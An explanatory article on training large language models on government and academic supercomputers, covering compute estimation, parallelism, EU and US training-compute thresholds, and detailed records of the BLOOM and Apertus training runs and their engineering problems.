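# Large language model training on government and academic supercomputers

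## Public supercomputers and how training compute is measured

A public supercomputer is a large computer that a government or university owns, or mostly pays for, and that many research projects share. Governments built these machines for science, to simulate the climate, fusion plasmas, proteins and, in some countries, nuclear weapons. In the United States, the Department of Energy owns the largest, including Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Japan's research institute RIKEN runs Fugaku, China has a network of national supercomputing centres, and the European Union buys machines jointly with member states. Researchers have also used them to train large language models. The first well-known example was BLOOM, which an international research collaboration trained on a French state machine in 2022.

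A project rarely has the whole supercomputer to itself. A research team applies for time, reviewers compare the proposals, and the centre grants an allocation in node-hours or GPU-hours. A node is one server, with one or more processors or accelerators. An accelerator is a chip, usually a GPU, that does most of the arithmetic in training, and a GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour. The team submits jobs to a queue, and scheduling software starts each job when enough nodes are free. Centres usually limit how long a job may run, often to about a day. Many simulations finish within that limit, but training a large language model can occupy hundreds or thousands of GPUs for months. The training therefore has to run as a long series of jobs, each starting from the model saved by the previous one. A company with its own data centre can dedicate a cluster to one training run for as long as it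 takes.

Drafters of any law or treaty that limits large training runs have to decide whether it covers public supercomputers. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes one such proposal, called Plan A. Its designers thought it safe to publish advances in AI algorithms because inspectors would monitor every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. If an agreement of that kind exempted national laboratories, a government could carry out a forbidden run on a computer it already owned, but covering them would mean giving inspectors access to machines that some states also use for defence work. The size of this problem depends on how much capacity the public machines have. Companies own most AI supercomputer capacity, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts the public sector's share of performance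 below 20 per cent.

### Parameters, tokens and the 6ND formula

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pretraining is the main and usually most costly stage of training. The model predicts the next token at each point in a huge body of text, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make the correct token slightly more probable. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes it as the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant.

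Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, and FLOP/s means operations per second. For a language model of the standard design, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass uses two, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many operations, so it adds four.

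A small model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens, therefore needs about 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues, 2023) applies the same formula to a model with 1 trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, and gets 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a million times more.

Parameter count alone can be a misleading guide to training compute. Trained on only 1 trillion tokens, the same trillion-parameter model would need 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth as much. Many recent models use a mixture of experts, a design in which each token uses only a small part of the parameters, so for them N has to be the number of parameters active for each token. Training a trillion-parameter mixture of experts with 50 billion active parameters takes roughly as much compute per token as training an ordinary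 50-billion-parameter model.

### The same figure from chips and hours

Training compute can also be calculated from hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran and the operations each delivered per second. This last quantity, the sustained throughput, is always well below the manufacturer's theoretical peak because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Utilisation is sustained throughput divided by theoretical peak at the same numerical precision.

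Each of Frontier's accelerator cards holds two units that software treats as separate GPUs, and each unit has a 16-bit peak of 191.5 trillion operations per second. In tests with a trillion-parameter model, Dash and colleagues reached 32 per cent of that peak, or about 61 trillion. In *A closer look at "training" a trillion-parameter model on Frontier*, Lockwood estimated that one of these GPUs would need about 900 years to train such a model on 1 trillion tokens. He warned that the estimate, which assumed the full theoretical peak, was very rough. At 32 per cent utilisation, training would take closer to 3,000 years.

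The European Commission's Joint Research Centre covers both methods, which it calls parameter-based and hardware-based estimation, in its *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. It notes that compute is hard to estimate for complex model designs and that there is no standard method. Parameter-based estimation needs parameter and token counts, which developers of open models usually publish. For a closed model, outsiders may know only roughly how many chips the company had and for how long.

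Even with perfect records, the two answers will not match exactly. One reason is that training software often saves memory by discarding activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, and recomputing them when the backward pass needs them. If it recomputes all of them, the hardware performs about 8ND operations for a model whose training takes 6ND by the formula.

Restarts add more GPU-hours, because when a node fails, the run goes back to the last checkpoint and repeats the work done since then. The centre's accounts include these repeated hours, but the formula counts each training token only once.

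Reported utilisation is ambiguous in a similar way. Some teams divide the operations the model needs by the hardware's peak, while others divide all the operations the hardware performed, including recomputation. With full recomputation, the same run has a utilisation of 30 per cent by the first method and 40 per cent by the second. The difference hardly matters when comparing runs that differ by a factor of ten or a hundred. It could matter near a legal limit, because a run of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the formula might involve almost 1.1 × 10²⁶ hardware operations.

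### Why a TOP500 rank is a poor guide

The TOP500 list, the best-known ranking of supercomputers, orders machines by how fast they solve a very large system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. A 64-bit number carries about 16 significant decimal digits. Scientific simulations often need that precision because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps.

Language model training tolerates much lower precision than 64-bit. Pilz and colleagues describe a move from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic between 2019 and 2025, and partly on to 8-bit, and they measure their main trends in 16-bit operations per second. Accelerators have special circuits for multiplying matrices at these lower precisions, and the speed gain over 64-bit varies greatly from chip to chip. By the makers' specifications, the 16-bit peak of Frontier's AMD MI250X is about four times its best 64-bit peak. For Nvidia's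 H100, one of the main chips in company data centres from 2023, the ratio is about fifteen. If two machines had the same 64-bit peak, one built from H100s would therefore have almost four times the 16-bit peak of one built from MI250Xs.

Entry to the list is also voluntary, and Pilz and colleagues found the list too incomplete to show trends in AI computing. In their own source material, xAI's Colossus was the leading system in March 2025, with 200,000 chips and a peak 16-bit performance of 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

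Manufacturers often advertise a second 16-bit peak, twice as high, for "sparse" matrices, in which half the entries are zero. Ordinary training does not benefit from this speedup, and Pilz and colleagues use the non-sparse figure. An H100's 8-bit peak is also about twice its 16-bit peak, so a comparison between a public machine and a company cluster is fair only if both estimates assume the same precision.

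### Splitting a model across thousands of chips

Large models do not fit on one accelerator. Dash and colleagues count at least 14 bytes of memory per parameter during training. Six hold the parameter itself, which the software keeps at two precisions, four hold its gradient (the direction and size of the next adjustment), and four hold the running average that guides the adjustments. A trillion-parameter model thus needs at least 14 terabytes. A Frontier GPU has 64 gigabytes, so one copy of the model fills about 220 GPUs, not counting memory for activations. Training software has three main ways to divide the work.

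Tensor parallelism splits each of the model's layers across several GPUs. Most of the work in a layer is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices or tensors. The software cuts each table into slices and places one on each GPU. The GPUs work on their slices at the same time, but they have to combine their partial results within every layer, on both the forward and the backward pass. This frequent communication requires the very fast links between GPUs inside a node, and Dash and colleagues advise against extending tensor parallelism beyond a single node.

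Pipeline parallelism places consecutive groups of a model's layers, called stages, on different GPUs. With twelve layers and four GPUs, the first GPU would hold layers one to three, the second layers four to six, and so on. The software divides each batch of training text into micro-batches and sends them through the stages one after another, as on an assembly line. GPUs exchange data only at the boundaries between stages, which reduces network traffic. However, later GPUs sit idle until the first micro-batch reaches them, and earlier ones run out of work near the end of the batch. This idle time is called the "pipeline bubble". In the simplest scheme, with p stages and m micro-batches, it equals (p − 1)/m of the working time. With eight stages, that is 11 per cent for 64 micro-batches and 44 per cent for 16.

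Data parallelism places a copy of the model on each GPU, or across each group of GPUs, and each copy processes a different part of the batch. All the copies then average their gradients and make the same adjustment, so they stay identical. This is the easiest way to use more chips, but more copies usually mean a larger batch, and beyond a certain size a larger batch adds little to what the model learns from each token. A variant called sharded data parallelism saves memory by spreading the parameters, gradients and running averages over all the GPUs and assembling each layer only when the calculation reaches it, but this requires more communication.

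Large runs combine these methods, typically with tensor parallelism inside each node, pipeline parallelism across a group of nodes, and data parallelism across the rest of the machine. A poor combination can leave chips idle while data moves across the network, so teams usually test many settings in short runs before committing an allocation to a long one. Some of the best-known results from public supercomputers come from such tests.

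### Legal thresholds and the size of leading runs

A threshold in the European Union's AI Act helps put the size of a training run in proportion. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total, according to the Commission's guidelines, reproduced by PPC Land (2025). The provider of such a model must notify the EU's AI Office. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission gained its powers of enforcement on 2 August 2026. The Act does not cover models built and put into service solely for scientific research, which exempts some work on public supercomputers but not models released for general use.

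The usual legal threshold for training compute in the United States is 10²⁶ FLOP. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use it to define the most advanced models, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. A federal reporting rule at the same level, part of President Biden's executive order of October 2023, lapsed when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

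The American threshold may come down. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has argued since June 2026 for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that such a low threshold would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). A tenfold cut would also make it much easier for a training run on a public machine to cross the threshold, unless lawmakers exempted research or small developers.

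The other yardstick is the leading run, meaning one of the largest company training runs of its time. Companies seldom publish how much compute these runs use, so most figures are estimates. The main source is Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the computing used to build AI models.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI, low precision, from hardware and training time |
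| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta, 2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI, high precision, from parameters and tokens |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI, 2025) | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI, low precision |
| Grok-3 (xAI, 2025) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI, high precision |
| Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | about 5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI, largest known run |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | below 10²⁶ | Anthropic's statement |

The Llama figure comes from the 6ND formula, as six times 405 billion parameters times 15.6 trillion tokens. For some closed models, Epoch AI instead infers compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute is known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so small differences between rows in the table mean little.

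Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the most advanced language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. However, its *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* argues that OpenAI's flagship of August 2025 probably took less compute than its predecessor. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to backslashN, that figure includes the reinforcement learning stage.

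McCandlish's statement casts doubt on some outside estimates but doesn't establish how much compute the largest runs use. An earlier calculation on the LessWrong page *My picture of the present in AI* gave about 10²⁷ FLOP for Claude Mythos, assuming 200,000 H100 chips, or their equivalent, running 8-bit arithmetic for three months at 40 per cent utilisation. Sacks also put leading models at roughly 10²⁷. In a reply to backslashN, the LessWrong writer Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" models may not include the biggest ones, and used a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ for Claude Fable 5.0. A reasonable reference range for a leading run in late 2026 is therefore about 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, with Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ as the best single figure.

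If strong models need less compute than outsiders assumed, more public machines could in principle train one. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might stay at the forefront without any single training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. But he attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms, much of which companies keep to themselves, and adds that experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning still take enormous amounts of compute. A university team using the same number of FLOP but only published methods should expect a weaker model.

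### What the different kinds of evidence can show

The strongest evidence that a public supercomputer can train a large language model is a completed run, meaning one that reached its planned number of tokens and produced a usable model. Such a run shows that the machine, its staff and its queueing rules could sustain the work for weeks or months despite failures. If the team also published its GPU-hours and throughput, anyone can estimate the compute by both methods and compare the results. Smaller completed models are good evidence that the software works on a particular kind of chip, but weaker evidence about runs ten or a hundred times larger, where communication and hardware failures become harder to manage.

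A scaling test is a run of hours or less that measures speed at a given model size and does not produce a usable model. Its throughput figures can be excellent evidence of what the hardware and software can do together for a short time, but they are easy to misreport. Dash and colleagues stated that they had not set out to train their models to completion, yet Lockwood found headlines saying they had trained a trillion-parameter model.

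Lists that name the machine used to train each model help show how common training on public supercomputers is, but many entries lack the details needed to calculate the compute used. Hardware inventories cover the most machines but require the most assumptions. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) estimates the monthly capacity of company sites by dividing the 16-bit compute all the chips can deliver in a month by the compute needed to train GPT-4. For a public supercomputer, the same calculation gives the capacity of the whole machine with no other projects running on it.

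## BLOOM and Apertus, two completed runs with full records

An international collaboration trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer in 2022, and two Swiss universities and the country's national supercomputing centre trained Apertus in 2025. Both teams released their models and reported the number of parameters, tokens, chips and GPU-hours, which is enough to estimate the training compute by both methods. Their engineers also published accounts of what went wrong, which few companies do for runs of this size.

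### BLOOM on Jean Zay

BLOOM came out of BigScience, an open collaboration that the AI company Hugging Face started with French researchers in natural language processing. More than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered, and hundreds contributed. At the time, companies trained almost all large language models. According to BigScience Workshop's *BLOOM* (2024), EleutherAI was the only non-corporate group outside China developing such models before the project began.

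GENCI, the French agency that buys supercomputers for research, awarded the project a public grant of computing time on Jean Zay, a machine that GENCI owns and the national research council's computing centre, IDRIS, operates. Hugging Face paid for the rest of the infrastructure. The run used 384 Nvidia A100 GPUs in 48 nodes, with four more nodes in reserve. According to GENCI's *Bloom* (2022), Jean Zay's A100 section had just over 400 GPUs, out of more than 3,100 in the machine. BLOOM therefore used about an eighth of the machine's GPUs for four months, including nearly all of those in the A100 section, which was the newest.

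BLOOM has 176 billion parameters, and its training text covers 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. The text totaled about 341 billion tokens, and the team at first planned to train on it once. During the run, new research suggested that models of this size should be trained on much more text, so the team added 25 billion tokens of repeated data, for a total of 366 billion.

According to BigScience's public training page, BLOOM's training started on 11 March 2022. The run lasted 118 days and used 1,082,990 GPU-hours. Running 384 GPUs for 118 days would use about 1.09 million GPU-hours, so the official total must cover almost all the time the GPUs were reserved, including hours when they were not training.

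### Why BLOOM's two compute estimates differ

BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and was trained on 366 billion tokens, so the 6ND formula gives 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The hardware estimate is about 50% higher, at 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP. It multiplies 1,082,990 GPU-hours by the throughput on BigScience's project page, about 150 trillion operations per second per GPU.

Most of the gap comes from recomputation, which raises the hardware's work from 6ND to about 8ND. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* reports that the team saved a checkpoint every 100 training steps, or about every three hours, so one step took about 108 seconds. Each step processed 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 4.2 million tokens. The 6ND formula therefore gives 107 trillion operations per second for each GPU, and full recomputation raises the figure to 143 trillion. This is close to the reported 150 trillion, so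 the reported throughput almost certainly includes the repeated work. A technique that avoids much of this recomputation appeared only after BLOOM was trained.

Lost time explains most of the remaining difference. At 4.2 million tokens per step, 366 billion tokens take about 87,000 steps, or 109 days at 108 seconds per step. Failures, restarts and slower stretches took up the other nine days, which the hardware estimate counts as full-speed training.

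The formula's 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP is better for comparing BLOOM with other models. It is about a fiftieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released the following year. The recomputation also affects the reported efficiency. GENCI and BigScience Workshop both report 156 trillion operations per second, half the A100's theoretical peak, but BigScience Workshop specifies that this was the fastest configuration. Utilisation, counting only the operations the model needed, was about 34 per cent while the model was training and 32 per cent over all the GPU-hours.

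### Failures before and during the BLOOM run

BLOOM was the team's second attempt at a very large model. They had first spent several months training a 104-billion-parameter model on older V100 GPUs, an effort Hugging Face calls "a complete failure". The training loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors, repeatedly spiked, and returning to an earlier checkpoint usually only postponed the next failure.

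The team blamed float16, the 16-bit number format used in the V100 runs. Its largest value is about 65,000, so 250 × 250 fits but 256 × 256 overflows, and an overflow can ruin a training step. The newer A100s support bfloat16, which also takes 16 bits but uses more of them for the exponent. It can represent numbers as large as 32-bit arithmetic can, though less precisely. The switch depended on the host machine getting the new chips in time. After it, the final run had a single loss spike and recovered quickly.

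The A100s arrived late, and the allocation had an end date. Hugging Face describes the two months before training started as the hardest part of the project, because the engineers were still writing and debugging the bfloat16 software. Some faults appeared only when they first ran the program on all 48 nodes. For example, it hung until they split its parameters into smaller groups.

Once training began, one or two GPUs failed each week. The team saved a checkpoint every three hours, so a failure meant losing an hour and a half of work on average. Spare nodes took over while the centre's staff replaced the faulty part. A PyTorch bug and a shortage of disk space caused longer stops of five to ten hours. The team had allowed for such losses when they chose the size of the model, and they finished on schedule.

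The job scheduler allowed only the person who had started a job to stop it, which was awkward for a team watching the run day and night from two continents. The engineers built a workaround that let any colleague end the job.

### BLOOM's electricity and emissions

GENCI gives the run's energy use as 433 megawatt-hours. Dividing this by the GPU-hours gives exactly 400 watts per GPU, the chip's maximum rated power. The figure therefore appears to be calculated by assuming full power throughout, rather than measured, and it leaves out processors, network and cooling.

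France generates most of its electricity from nuclear power, so the emissions from training BLOOM were low for the energy used. In *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023) estimated them at 24.7 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent. BigScience Workshop compares BLOOM with OPT, a Meta model of almost the same size. Training OPT used less electricity (324 megawatt-hours) but caused about 70 tonnes of emissions because the power came from a dirtier grid.

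Estimates of BLOOM's emissions vary widely when they include more than the GPUs' own consumption. Luccioni and colleagues estimate 50.5 tonnes, including equipment manufacturing and the rest of the equipment's operation. BigScience Workshop estimates 81 tonnes, including 11 from manufacturing and 45 from power drawn by idle equipment. Idle power is hard to assign on a shared machine because the network and storage would have been running anyway. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) gives 220 tonnes, which it attributes to its assumptions about BLOOM's training location and electricity source. Outside estimates for models without published records could be just as far off.

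### Apertus on Alps

The Swiss Federal Institutes of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL) and Zurich (ETH Zurich) developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano. They released it in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The model, training data and software are all public. The developers removed web pages whose owners had opted out of AI training by January 2025, even from copies of the web collected years earlier.

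The Apertus training ran on Alps, a machine that CSCS shares among climate and weather researchers, other scientists and AI projects. Its largest section has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips, four to a node. Each GH200 combines a GPU with a conventional processor. The larger Apertus model used up to 4,096 of the section's chips, or 38 per cent.

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2026) reports that both models trained on 15 trillion tokens from 1,811 languages, with about 40 per cent of the data in languages other than English. The team originally planned for 9 trillion tokens. They could extend the run because they kept the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the parameters, constant for most of the run and lowered it only at the end. Many other schedules lower it from early on and require a fixed end point. Being able to extend a run is useful on a shared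 machine, where the available time may change.

*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the production run for the 70-billion-parameter model took roughly three months and more than 6 million GPU-hours. In scaling experiments with up to 4,096 chips, each chip processed about 723 tokens per second. Strong-scaling efficiency was about 80 per cent at the largest size, meaning that when a fixed amount of work was spread over more chips, each chip did about 80 per cent as much as in the small baseline configuration. The rest of its time went mainly on communication and waiting.

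### Checking the Apertus figures

The formula gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Apertus's 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. Each chip processed 723 tokens per second, which amounts to about 304 trillion useful operations per second, or 31 per cent of its theoretical peak of 989 trillion. Six million GPU-hours at that rate give 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, within 5 per cent of the formula's result. The per-chip rate is calculated from tokens processed, so it excludes recomputation, unlike BLOOM's reported throughput.

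The run's three-month length is also consistent with the tested speed. The team doubled the number of nodes after 4.4 trillion tokens, and Coles and colleagues show part of the run on 2,048 chips. At the tested speed, training on 4.4 trillion tokens with 2,048 chips and then 10.6 trillion with 4,096 would take about 76 days, leaving around two weeks for interruptions.

The GPU-hour total may be too low, however. Processing 15 trillion tokens in 6 million GPU-hours requires an average of 694 tokens per second per chip, only 4 per cent below the tested speed. Such a small loss is hard to believe for a run that restarted frequently in its early weeks. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effective speed of the successor model's 70-billion-parameter training was about 30 per cent below the sustained speed, after counting job start-up, checkpoints and stalls. A similar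 loss in the first run would bring its total to about 8 million GPU-hours.

The energy estimate also suggests that the 6 million GPU-hours may leave out much of the time when chips were reserved but not training. Xu and colleagues estimate that the original pretraining used roughly 5 gigawatt-hours, assuming 560 watts per chip. That corresponds to about 8.9 million GPU-hours, almost exactly what 4,096 chips would use in 90 days, and the smaller model probably accounts for less than a million of them. This does not affect the compute estimate of 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which depends only on the size of the model and the amount of text.

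### The two runs compared

| | BLOOM | Apertus 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Year and machine | 2022, Jean Zay | 2025, Alps |
| Parameters | 176 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 366 billion | 15 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 2 | 214 |
| Chips | 384 A100 | up to 4,096 GH200 |
| GPU-hours | 1.08 million | over 6 million |
| Training compute (6ND) | 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Useful operations per second per chip | about 107 trillion | about 304 trillion |
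| Utilisation, without recomputation | 34 per cent | 31 per cent |

Apertus has fewer than half as many parameters as BLOOM, but it took 16 times as much compute to train because its developers used far more text. A smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run afterwards, which matters to the public bodies and small companies that Apertus is meant for.

Utilisation barely changed even though the Swiss run used more than ten times as many chips, which is strong evidence that a public centre can run thousands of chips efficiently as one system. The GH200 figure somewhat understates how efficiently the engineers used the chips, because CSCS limits each module to 660 watts and a chip under that limit cannot reach its nominal peak.

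The compute used in company runs grew at least as fast over the same years. Apertus used about a sixth of the compute of Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta had released a year earlier, and about an eightieth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which came out the same summer as Apertus. Its compute was 63 per cent of the European Union's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for systemic risk.

### What the engineers had to fix on Alps

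Every component of Alps had worked for other projects before Apertus, but faults appeared when thousands of chips used all the components together for weeks. In this kind of training, every GPU waits for the others at each step, so one slow or broken node holds up the whole run.

Storage caused much of the early trouble. Alps keeps research data on Lustre, a file system that spreads files over many storage servers. The tokenised text for Apertus filled 63 terabytes in about 2,800 files. Thousands of processes read these files while unrelated projects used the same servers, so the training speed varied with the other projects' load. The engineers moved the text to flash storage, which handles many small reads better, and sent the checkpoints, which are large continuous files, to hard disks. They also split the 20-gigabyte software images across several servers, because every node loaded them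 at once when a job started.

Some of these problems came back when the team trained the 8-billion-parameter model, even though it ran on fewer nodes. A smaller model processes text faster, so it needs more data per second from the disks, and storage tuned for a large model may not be fast enough.

The network slowed down as the number of nodes grew. Coles and colleagues traced the cause to libfabric, the library through which programs use the machine's network. The network sorts messages into classes so that urgent ones can pass bulk data, but one small control message was being sent in the default class. When the network was busy, this message waited behind other traffic, and the GPUs that needed it sat idle. The fix is now in the public version of libfabric, so other centres with the same network can use it. Mismatched versions of libfabric and a related plug-in also caused instability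 and slow restarts. The engineers also combined many small exchanges of gradients into fewer large ones, because each exchange has a fixed delay regardless of its size.

Nodes also crashed, mainly because of a race condition in the Linux kernel, a bug that appears only when two operations overlap in a particular way. A developer had published a patch in 2022, but the newest kernel version validated for Alps still had the bug. The engineers worked around it by building the corrected function into Nvidia's GPU driver, which they could install quickly. Another driver feature, which moves frequently used data into GPU memory, flooded some processor cores with interrupts, so the engineers turned it off until Nvidia fixed it.

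Another fault was specific to the GH200, whose processor and GPU share one memory system. Linux keeps copies of recently read files in free memory, which on these chips included the GPU's own fast memory. It should have cleared the copies when the training program needed the space, but a defect often prevented this. Jobs then ran out of memory on different nodes each time, which made the cause hard to find. The engineers emptied the file caches before every job and rejected any node with less than 90 per cent of its GPU memory available. The caches could still refill during a long job until a later driver version fixed the problem.

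Errors that are rare on a few nodes become common at this scale. During reinforcement learning, which followed the main training, two programs on the same node sometimes picked the same network port at random and failed. Coles and colleagues put the probability at about 0.6 per cent in small tests and 78 per cent on 256 nodes. That is roughly what a 0.6 per cent chance on each node would produce, since 1 − 0.994²⁵⁶ is about 0.79. A test on a few nodes would probably have missed the fault.

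### Time limits, checkpoints and other users

Alps limits how long a job can run, so the team split the three months of training into a chain of jobs. They set the scheduler to run only one at a time, which prevented two copies of the run from overlapping after a failure. Shortly before a job reached its limit, the scheduler sent it a warning, and the training program saved a final checkpoint and stopped. CSCS also allowed longer jobs than usual.

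Unplanned failures also required regular checkpoints. Each save slows the training, but longer gaps between saves mean repeating more work after a crash. The team used the Young–Daly formula, which puts the best interval at about √(2SM), where S is the time a checkpoint takes and M is the average time between failures. If a checkpoint took 30 seconds and the run failed every ten hours, the best interval would be about 25 minutes. The Apertus team saved every 250 steps, which at full speed was about every 24 minutes, compared with every three hours for BLOOM. More frequent saving makes sense because Apertus used ten times as many chips. If its 4,096 chips failed as often as those in the BLOOM run, there would be 10 to 20 failures a week.

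Before the main repairs, training speed on 2,048 chips varied widely and the run restarted often. Afterwards, the speed was steady apart from short, predictable dips. The centre's engineers made the improvements with Nvidia and HPE, the machine's manufacturer.

CSCS can move nodes between research communities by changing the nodes' software settings, and it lent Apertus extra nodes to meet release deadlines. At other times, higher-priority work, including calculations connected with the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual supercomputing award, took most of the machine. A storm also interrupted the lake-water cooling. Pretraining of both models lasted from March to early August 2025.

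The work on Apertus also affected other projects at CSCS. Preparing the text made the shared file system less available to them for a time. When the team checked which websites had opted out of AI training, internet providers noticed the large number of requests from CSCS and suspected an attack. If they had blocked the centre's addresses, unrelated research would have lost access to outside services.

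### How Apertus scored

Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared the instruction-following versions of Apertus with other open models of the time. OLMo 2 is the closest equivalent because the Allen Institute for AI also publishes its training data. Meta and Alibaba released the parameters of Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 but not the training text.

| Average score | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
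|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 61.8 | 67.2 | 71.6 | 73.1 |
| Common sense | 66.7 | 69.5 | 62.0 | 60.1 |
| Coding | 60.0 | 55.4 | 85.7 | 85.0 |
| Mathematics | 51.6 | 57.4 | 68.6 | 69.4 |
| Reasoning | 55.2 | 71.0 | 80.8 | 76.6 |
| Following instructions | 75.0 | 83.3 | 89.8 | 85.0 |
| Cultural knowledge | 61.5 | 58.1 | 69.6 | 66.8 |

Apertus was well behind the two company models in everything except common sense, and OLMo 2 beat it in five of the seven categories with fewer than half the parameters. Apertus's strengths were languages and regional knowledge, and it translated between German and Romansh, Switzerland's fourth official language, better than Llama 3.3.

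Pretraining alone does not seem to explain the gap. Before any instruction training, Apertus averaged 67.5 per cent on six general tests, against 67.3 for Llama 3.1-70B and 69.8 for Qwen2.5-72B, according to Swiss AI's documentation page, *Apertus*. However, the 8-billion-parameter Apertus scored 65.8, so these tests hardly separate a small model from one almost nine times its size.

Later training stages probably explain much of the difference. Most of the rival models had gone through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which improves mathematics and coding, and Apertus had not. The developers' data rules also reduced performance. In an experiment with the smaller model, removing instruction data with restrictive licences lowered the average score from 0.466 to 0.435. Neither choice had much to do with the machine in Lugano. A public supercomputer can supply enough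 pretraining compute for a good open model, but the model's quality also depends on data and methods that companies had developed further.

### Apertus 1.5

The Swiss team followed up in 2026 with Apertus 1.5, made by continued pretraining, in which an existing model is trained on new material. The larger model received 2 trillion more tokens and the smaller one 4 trillion. For the larger model, this took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, an eighth of its original training compute but twice that of BLOOM. Its total is now about 7.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still under the European threshold.

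Both models can now interpret images and sound, but they answer only in text. They can take in 262,144 tokens at once, four times as many as before, and users can switch on a mode that makes them reason before answering. This time the training included reinforcement learning. On a test of calling outside software tools, the larger model rose from 58.0 to 70.1 per cent, just below Llama 3.3's 71.6. It got slightly worse at short factual questions, and its rate of false answers rose from 54.0 to 59.6 per cent.

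In EPFL's *Apertus 1.5*, Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says the project aims to provide trustworthy, transparent AI that organisations can build on and is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents, and a Basel news outlet uses it to prepare local political news.

The job records of Apertus 1.5 show how often training on a shared machine is interrupted. The main training of the larger model used 2,048 chips and took 734 hours of running time across 101 jobs. The average job lasted about seven hours before a failure, a time limit or another user's reservation ended it. For about two weeks, another project needed all of Alps, and Apertus could train only at night and at weekends.

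Training of the larger model also stopped before it had seen all the planned images and audio, because the team needed the nodes for its next Apertus pretraining campaign. Xu and colleagues think this is one reason the model is hardly better than the small one at understanding images and audio. Public ownership did not cause the conflict, but the case shows that a fixed allocation can limit a model even when the hardware works.

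### Failed runs and staff time

GPU-hour totals usually cover only the run that produced the final model, and the rest of a project's computing can be larger. BigScience Workshop estimates that the final BLOOM run caused 37 per cent of the project's computing emissions, and that the rest came from earlier training runs, evaluation and similar work. For Apertus 1.5, the logged training took about 2 million GPU-hours, while the whole project was allocated 9 million. The difference includes later training stages, evaluation, experiments and failures.

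One of those failures was the first attempt at the smaller Apertus 1.5 model. The team had doubled the learning rate because that had worked better in small experiments, but the result did not carry over to the full run. They had also kept the training data in separate personal folders, with no single list of it, and the launch program left out high-quality English text, mathematics and computer code. The model's language scores dropped and did not recover, so the team discarded the run and started again. At another point, automatic clean-up rules on Alps deleted part of the prepared data, which the team had to regenerate.

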